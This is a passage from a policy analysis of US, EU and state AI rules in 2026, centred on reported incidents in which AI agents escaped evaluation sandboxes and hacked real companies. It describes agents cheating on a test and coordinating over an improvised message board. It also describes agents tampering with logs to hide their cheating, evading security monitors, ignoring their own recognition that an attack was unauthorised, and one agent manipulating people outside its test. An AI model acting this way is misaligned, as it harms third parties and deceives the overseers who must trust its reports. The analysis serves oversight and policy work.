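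### Leaving the states free

Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the June draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, and that state lawmakers had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates this argument. California can amend SB 53 to require developers to report such an attack. The FRONTIER Act would bar that amendment as a new obligation on incident reporting. The bill would probably have closed this gap itself, but California could not close later ones, and the companies would have only one legislature to persuade.

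Opponents also doubt that federal officials would enforce the replacement. The duties would depend on the Commerce Department, which stopped collecting safety reports in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek fines.

Both objections weaken as the federal duties get stronger. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium failed that test completely, while the FRONTIER Act comes close to passing it on frontier risk alone.

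### Who opposed preemption

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the June draft as reopening a fight between the states and the Trump administration. The fight does not divide neatly along party lines. The White House put pressure on its own allies in Florida and Utah, both Republican states, and Republicans in Illinois co-sponsored SB 315 five months after Trump's order.

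Republican leaders in Washington mostly wanted preemption, and Democrats split over what they would accept in exchange. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that preferred compromise and another that wanted sweeping rules. It also reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the June draft within a week of its release. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

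### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor. Bills not passed by early January lapse when the current Congress ends.

The defence bill remained a possible route for preemption, as it had been a year before. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the main federal moves listed the executive order, the March framework and the FTC's statement, but no preemption clause in the defence bill. Someone could still propose one, because negotiators often settle the bill's text in the last weeks.

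The known lawsuits over preemption and disclosure challenge state laws other than SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On 15 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so it would still allow a case like this if the state relied on those laws.

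Democrats take control of the House in January, and the terms of the bargain are already changing. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. On 1 December she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. A floor would address Carson's objection, but it would also give up much of the uniformity that Republicans wanted, and Trump would have to sign the bill.

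Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the one in the June draft. Its definition of an incident is narrower in that most kinds must cause harm, but broader in that it includes a model deceiving its developer. If a court compared the laws as a whole, New York might lose its deadline. If it compared them clause by clause, New York's deadline and deception clause would stand, federal law would override its harm requirement, and developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

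## The US security order of June 2026 and the AI agent breaches

While Congress argued over the state laws, the White House resumed trying to find out what the most capable models could do before their release, an effort it had abandoned in January 2025. This time its reason was cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* refers to a "Mythos crisis", in which AI found flaws in software faster than people could report and fix them.

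Officials then drafted an order that, according to The Next Web, would have required developers to submit frontier models for review 90 days before release. Trump rejected the draft on 21 May and called off the signing ceremony, worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". AI companies had argued that mandatory tests would slow them down while their Chinese competitors faced nothing similar. On 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on preemption, Trump signed a weaker version in private.

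### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to protect government networks and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies would look for software flaws and arrange repairs. Only section 3 deals with testing models.

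Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access to it.

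CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes this as a preview before public release. But under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets it.

| Point | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How a model qualified in practice | Computing power used in training | Cyber capabilities, measured in secret |
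| Dangers in the definition | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities only |
| What developers must do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Nothing |
| What the government can get | The companies' own reports | Access to the model, if the developer agrees |
| Who runs it | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, which consult Commerce |

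The new arrangement could tell officials more than the old one in one respect, because government experts may examine the model themselves. Under Biden, companies described the tests they had chosen to run. An NSA team that had a model for a month could look for deception as well as hacking skill, unless its agreement with the developer limited how it used the model. But the order does not call for a test for deception.

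The order does not mention loss of control, and the words "safety", "oversight" and "control" do not appear in it. The Next Web reported that the order also addresses AI safety research, but the published text has no provision on it. The order also leaves out biological weapons, which were in the AI Action Plan a year earlier. The drafters addressed only the danger that Mythos had made urgent.

The cyber threshold would still cover many of the models that matter most for loss of control, because a model must be good at hacking to break out of a well-built sandbox. But the threshold measures skill, so a model that attacks only on request could score the same as one that attacks whenever it gets stuck.

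Section 4, on crime, has a similar limit. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud laws against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. The order mentions AI agents once, as something a criminal might use. If an agent breaks into a company's servers without anyone's instructions, prosecutors would have no obvious defendant under this section.

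In May 2026, several governments jointly issued guidance on AI agents that lists misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what people wanted, as a security risk. The American order's focus on security therefore did not require its drafters to leave out a model's own conduct.

### How voluntary the framework was

Just Security, an online legal journal, counted two uses of "voluntary" in the order, both in its main operative provisions. It argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. The order also states that section 3 may not be read as authorising mandatory licences or clearance.

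In practice, the government soon restricted access to AI models by other means. Less than two weeks after the signing, it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision relied on export control law and had apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, with no formal test or agreed threshold. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

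Both interventions restricted who could use a model. That makes sense if the danger is a foreign spy or a criminal who gets around a model's refusals, but it has little effect on how a model behaves inside the company that built it.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Details emerged after officials met leading technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe an exemption for cheaper models whose developers make them openly available. This exemption could make loss of control harder to prevent, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

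The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the British institute, which depends on the same developers for access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was "voluntary" in name only. That is plausible after what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but even a compulsory framework could test only hacking skill, and outsiders cannot tell whether this one covers how models behave when unsupervised.

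### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, seven weeks after the order, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gives a longer account. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had put the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round both restrictions and improvised a shared message board.

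Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats from Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Most already had the right answers by then, but they had read a public description of the test and believed that the scoring would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

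The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the events had not affected its customers' data.

One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a "GO" message. Some refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many of the agents could evidently tell that the attack was wrong, but this did not reliably stop them.

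OpenAI missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The company began to stop the runs on 19 July and connected its models with the Hugging Face attack a day later, after Hugging Face had publicly announced an intrusion.

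Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series that OpenAI had just restricted to vetted users under government pressure. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The June order's access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it might never have begun for this model. OpenAI could have asked officials to assess the model during development, but was not required to.

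#### How OpenAI's description changed

In July, OpenAI called the event a security incident and announced the usual measures after a hack, such as investigating with the victim, fixing the flaw and tightening controls on its own infrastructure. Five weeks later it called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It named four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt one another's goals.

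OpenAI had found part of the cause in its own training. In one run, agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and some received rewards for succeeding that way. The company paused some of its training, delayed its next model, Astra, and extended its monitoring to tests it had not covered. It calculated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

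OpenAI had legal reasons to keep calling the attack a security incident, even though a company in this position gains something by sounding candid. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A statement that training rewarded the wrong behaviour is more useful to a plaintiff than one describing a software flaw.

### Anthropic's four incidents

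OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two it had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake that both Anthropic and its testing partner missed had left the connection open. In one case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked the real one. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.) It also distinguished its case from OpenAI's, whose models had broken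 through a barrier.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a fuller assessment some weeks later. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding any others of similar severity. It now thought that its models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

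The evidence for the new view came largely from experiments. Researchers restarted the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, from various points in the transcript. They edited the evidence to make it clearer that the model was dealing with the real internet. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly went on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about these rates because the models always stated first, correctly, that the test was a simulation.

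The disclosures of the two companies differ in ways that matter for any judgement about control.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Way out of the test | Broke through the isolation | Used a connection left open by mistake |
| Cooperation | Hundreds of agents working together | One model working alone in each run |
| Aim | Cheating on a test | Completing the assigned exercise |
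| Concealment | Days of attempts to hide the cheating, according to METR | None found |
| Who noticed | The victim, then the developer | The developer, in a later review |

Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. At least two of Anthropic's incidents, in January and April, happened before Trump signed the June order. If developers had been required to look for such incidents and report them, the officials drafting the order might have known that models were already breaking into companies without being asked to.

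### What METR told the Senate

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee on disaster management questioned witnesses about the attack at a hearing (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

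In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had investigated the attack together. Painter said that the agents had worked out how to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in at Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

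Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, explained that goal in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) by comparing the agents to students who steal the answer key, then look for surveillance footage that might expose them and try to swap it. For loss of control, this is the most worrying part of the case. An agent that tampers with the record of its actions is working against the people who check it, which goes further than ignoring a limit by breaking into a website to find an answer.

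Three researchers investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days and had to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. They did not think that agent had deceived them, but they could not confirm this. They also focused on one week in July, although the first signs dated from May. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the attack. The figures Painter gave the Senate are still the best available, since they come from people outside OpenAI who saw the agents' messages and reasoning.

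METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. We can't tell from this count how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many other incidents companies have missed or kept to themselves. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, made the same point at the hearing.

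Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, went further than METR. They wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack, and that everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony. By December, the European Commission was considering formal investigations, which would partly fill this gap.

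### "Rogue AI" in Congress

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that an OpenAI system had "gone rogue" and that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress had already proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Fifty-one House Democrats used "rogue AI" in letters, and by the end of September the phrase was in the title of a Republican-chaired hearing.

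In June a House subcommittee had held a hearing on related matters titled "The AI Security Landscape" (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The change from "security" in June to "rogue" in September may reflect the breaches, but the two hearings had different chairmen. Hawley was probably already interested in the subject, since a year earlier he and Richard Blumenthal had proposed the bill with the widest definition of loss of control. The letters are better evidence that the breaches changed how people in Congress talked, because so many members signed them.

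Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment, told the hearing about a hacker who had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This was misuse, so it fitted the hearing's title only loosely. While "AI security" had often excluded a model's own conduct, "rogue AI" was now used broadly enough to include an ordinary criminal's use of a capable tool.

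Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, came closest to addressing the gap in the June order. Criminal statutes traditionally require proof that a person intended the act, and with an autonomous agent there may be no such person. Ohm suggested strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the company would pay whether or not it was at fault. Hawley put the principle more simply: "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm's version is narrower and would probably not cover the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody and did not hit a power station or a hospital.

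Senators from both parties also worried about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, thought that slowing down could leave the United States behind, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His argument bears on loss of control because a country might race to build agents that hack its rivals, but it gains nothing from agents it cannot direct.

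### Does "rogue" describe what happened?

In each breach, a company told its models to hack, turned off some of their protections and failed to contain them. The breaches did not involve a machine forming its own purposes and turning on its makers, which is what "rogue" suggests to many readers. On this view they were engineering failures. The familiar remedies are to isolate the test network, check that the isolation works and act on alarms.

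Anthropic's July report was the best statement of this position because it rested on specific facts. The models had been misinformed about their situation, and none had pursued a goal of its own. Even the later, harsher assessment said the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's results also give the engineers some support. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same kind of task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and instructions that ChatGPT users get.

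The word can also shift blame. A company whose staff saw an alarm and let a test continue might prefer the public to focus on its agents' strange behaviour. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) uses the phrase but asks Congress to look at systemic failures with a view to regulation, which returns attention to the companies.

The counterargument is that containment differs from control. Containment stops an agent from reaching anything it could damage, whereas control means that the agent keeps to its limits even when it could break them. Cotra called an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will look for the remaining holes. Anthropic had reached much the same position by its second assessment, in which it wrote that Claude "should behave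 appropriately when other layers fail".

The evidence favours this reply, even after OpenAI's hundredfold reduction. If 700 agents out of 10,000 join an attack, a hundredfold cut would still leave about seven. This calculation is rough, since agents recruited one another and a smaller group might never have got started, but companies run far more than 10,000 agents. The engineering account explains how the agents got out, but not why some of them recognised that an attack was unauthorised and went ahead.

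Both companies now rely heavily on monitoring as a safeguard, and it still depends largely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that the environment was simulated. At the hearing, Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

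Before the July disclosures, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had used "rogue" more carefully, defining a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR had studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. The definition does not require rebellion, and the OpenAI case comes close to meeting it. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but for days it did not know what they were doing together.

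The breaches also meet some definitions of loss of control but not others. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, which is enough to meet the definition in the EU's code. But it could stop them once it understood what was happening, so the case does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on the think tank's warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5. One of the three was the British institute's own test, in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people outside it.

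## Why the wording lasted in some places and not in others

After the breaches of 2026, officials in Brussels, London and Washington all talked about AI agents escaping control, but they worked from very different texts. The table compares the cases on the four questions about a change of wording (name, written mandate, work and legal duty), as of early December 2026.

| Case | Name | Written mandate on control | Work | Legal duty |
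|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, revoked January 2025 | Replacement order is about "leadership" | Clause on evading control gone; research on AI control kept in the Action Plan | Survey of developers stopped | Duty to report test results ended |
| Summits in Paris and New Delhi | "Safety" became "Action", then "Impact" | Absent in Paris; no pillar of its own in New Delhi | No agreed risk thresholds | None before or after |
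| UK institute | "Safety" became "Security" | Kept, in ministers' statements to Parliament | Grew | None before or after |
| US institute | "Safety" became "Standards and Innovation" | Dropped for American models | More models tested, but published tests cover other subjects | None before or after |
| US security order, June 2026 | "Security" in the title | Cyber capabilities only | Testing framework unpublished | None, because testing is voluntary |
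| EU rules for general-purpose models | No change | "Loss of control" named in the code | 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | No change | Human oversight kept, with some exemptions | Standards late | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | New laws | "Loss of control" named as a reportable incident | No public summaries of reports yet | New duties with small fines |

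Agence Europe reported the AI Office's staffing figure a few months before the office's enforcement powers began. The figure is lower than the experts who drafted the code wanted. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, called for 100 people on safety and 200 to implement the whole Act.

The name changes don't reliably predict the other changes in the table. After dropping "safety", the British institute did more on loss of control, its American counterpart published nothing comparable, and the summits stopped discussing it. None of the three had imposed legal duties, so renaming them removed none. Elsewhere, duties shrank under the American reporting survey and the EU's high-risk rules, but grew in Europe and three American states for makers of the largest models.

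The separate entry for a system's own conduct lasted, and drafters in Brussels and Sacramento later renamed it "loss of control". It is therefore also slightly misleading to say that the wording lasted.

### What each text would have required after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into 41 of Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July. The deadlines below count from that day and assume that each text applied.

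| Text | Did OpenAI have to report the attack? | Deadline | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | Test results yes, the attack itself perhaps not | The next survey | Whether an escape is a test result |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 4 August, if so | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the statutory sense |
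| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | 23 July, if so | The same, and whether the state adds reporting rules |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably yes | 25 July, under the code | Whether the duty covers an unreleased model |

#### The two federal orders

The revoked order's reporting duty covered more of this case than its critics or defenders might expect. It included models in development, so the main attacker would not have been exempt as a research model OpenAI never meant to sell. Developers had to report tests of whether a model could discover and exploit software flaws, and Axios describes ExploitGym, the test the agents were trying to cheat on, in almost those words. The duty applied above 10^26 computing operations. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI does not give the research model's figure but calls the model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship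 that summer.

The order asked for test results and had no category for incidents, so a company could have sent the Commerce Department the scores and left out the escape. Commerce had also run only one survey by January 2025. Even under its draft rule for quarterly reports, officials might have learned of the attack from the newspapers first. The order's clause on evading control "through means of deception or obfuscation" describes agents that tamper with logs fairly well, but it was part of a definition and did not itself require a report.

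Executive Order 14409 required nothing of OpenAI. Its most relevant part is the clearinghouse for software flaws. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software packages for them. Officials and companies could use the clearinghouse to get such a flaw repaired, but the order makes no provision for the agents that found it.

#### California and New York

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, asserts without argument that the attack would not have triggered a report under the laws of California, Illinois or New York. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says California's law did not require a report because it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

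The harm requirement rules out three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, requires no injury. KQED's second reason is meant to deal with this kind, but it is weaker than it looks. The statute exempts an evaluation "designed to elicit" the behaviour in question, which here is deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and OpenAI did not set out to learn whether its agents would hide from its own security staff.

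There is some evidence that the agents hid. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that they evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but put less effort into avoiding people. California's attorney general could argue that the evasion was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

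The attorney general would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would reply that an attack involving 41 servers falls far short of 50 casualties. But the company itself called the attack a "warning shot" in August, which would be awkward to explain to a judge. So "probably not" is the right entry for July, when OpenAI knew little about the concealment. By the end of August there was a respectable argument for a report, though it is unclear when the 15 days would have started.

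New York's law lists the same incidents, so the same question would arise there from January, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. An attack like this one would have been hard to exclude under the broader test that the state legislature passed in June 2025. The state's new office might restore some of that broader coverage by rule, if the courts allow it.

#### The European Union

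The EU's rules are the most likely to have required a report, and also the hardest to interpret. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in full in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers much the same harms to people, infrastructure, rights and property as the code's timetable, but does not list break-ins as such. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives providers five days to report them.

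The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the EU AI Act, and missing one of its deadlines is presumably not conclusive evidence of a breach.

The Next Web identifies a second problem. Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and the research model was never placed there. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the reporting duty, suggests otherwise, because it refers to incidents that "the development or use of the model causes". A recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks, so a court would have to decide how far this one extends the reporting duty. The Commission would have an easier case with the other attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun offering it to a limited group of users in late June, though lawyers could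 argue about whether that counts as placing it on the market.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is a legal scholar who sits on the Commission's scientific panel in a personal capacity, so this is one informed opinion and does not commit the Commission. Herbosch notes that OpenAI had in any case told the AI Office about the attack.

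Two further incidents show how unsettled reporting practice is. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the company filed a formal report, although nothing was stolen and there was no measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

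Outside researchers found the wiki. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident is of little use if the company does not look for incidents. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report incidents (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025). None of the American texts above has an equivalent.

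### One signature or a new majority

Legal form is the most obvious explanation for the difference between Washington and the states. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other documents with one signature. Postponing the EU's high-risk duties took from November 2025 to July 2026 and needed approval from the Parliament and the national governments. Republicans in Congress have still not managed to override the state AI laws.

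The political scientist George Tsebelis has a general theory of policy change that fits the American record well, though it was not written with AI in mind. He calls the people whose agreement is needed to change a policy "veto players", and argues that a policy becomes harder to change as their number grows and their preferences diverge. An American president can act by order without persuading any other veto player, but needs both houses of Congress to override SB 53 by statute.

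Wording also lasts more easily in a statute or executive order, which stays in force if nobody acts, than in summit declarations, which each host drafts anew. A subject drops out of the next declaration unless somebody insists on it. No government has withdrawn the Bletchley wording, but nobody with influence over the Paris draft pressed for a line on control, so the declaration had none. Leaving it out required no decision as explicit as a revocation.

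Legal form explains the British institute's case worst. The institute's work on control grew, although its mandate on models' own conduct rests on a letter and a written statement from one minister, which another minister could quickly drop. By this explanation, the mandate should have been among the first to go.

Legal form does not explain why the British government kept loss of control as a subject while the American government dropped it for American models. Both countries' institutes were founded in the same month, rested on ministerial direction, and depended on voluntary agreements with much the same companies. Legal form determines how easily a government can remove the wording, but not whether it wants to, and in London no one in charge seems to have wanted to.

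A statute also guarantees little when a majority wants to change it. European legislators postponed Article 14, the rule on human oversight, through the same procedure that is supposed to protect it, and Colorado's legislature replaced its AI act before any court had ruled on it.

### Wording inherited from 2023 and 2024

A second possibility is that later drafters copied old wording about control, which governments had written at Bletchley and Seoul when the subject was fashionable. The EU fits this explanation best. Legislators put the Bletchley words into a recital of the AI Act in 2024. The code's first draft appeared that November, before Trump took office, and already listed loss of control.

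The code inherited the language on control through law as well as habit. Each commitment opens by listing the provisions of the Act on which it rests, and the commitment on identifying risks rests on Article 55 and recital 110, which contains the Bletchley wording. If the drafters had left control out, they would have had to explain why they were ignoring a passage they cited.

California only partly fits the explanation that the wording was left over from earlier texts. Wiener reused SB 1047's idea of a model acting without human oversight in SB 53. But SB 1047's list of harms had no clause on evading the developer's control, and the phrase "loss of control" entered SB 53 in 2025, after the mood in Washington had changed.

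The Paris statement is the real counterexample. No other text had more earlier material to draw on, with the promises made at Seoul and a new scientific report that had a section on loss of control. The French organisers had both available but wrote about jobs and energy.

The old wording survived where drafters worked from the old text, which summit organisers need not do. This reuse is a good explanation of why the EU, California, New York and Illinois describe the risk in such similar terms, but a weak one of why anyone started from the earlier text in the first place.

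### Experts with a hand in the drafting

Worry about loss of control started among researchers, so it would make sense if it lasted where researchers wrote the rules, as they did in Brussels. The code's title page lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio. They described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and said the chapter had gone through several rounds of comments and "difficult trade-offs". They also included a rule that signatories interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which makes it harder for a company to avoid a commitment on a technicality.

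Three of the nine, Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission. So do Charlotte Stix, lead author of the Apollo study of loss of control, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo. On 9 October 2026 the Commission convened the panel for a special meeting on "incidents of loss of control of models". The Commission was now officially describing events with a phrase that began as one of four risks in a voluntary code.

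In California, experts wrote a report and legislators wrote the law, SB 53. Stix and colleagues see the report echoed in the law's mention of loss of control.

Expert support was not enough in California or at the Paris summit. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, publicly supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. In Paris, the signatories passed over Bengio's report.

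Perhaps the wording lasted where the person who could reject it had asked for the advice. Newsom convened the California group himself after the veto, and rejecting a bill built on its recommendations would have been embarrassing. The Commission appointed the code's drafters and then had to accept or reject their work as a whole. The organisers in Paris, by contrast, had inherited the safety report from Britain's summit. This version of the explanation fits better, but it is close to circular, because a government that commissions people like Bengio to write its rules already takes the subject seriously and can hardly be surprised by what they write. It also doesn't easily explain New York and Illinois, which copied California and had no expert groups of their own.

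### Narrow duties that companies could accept

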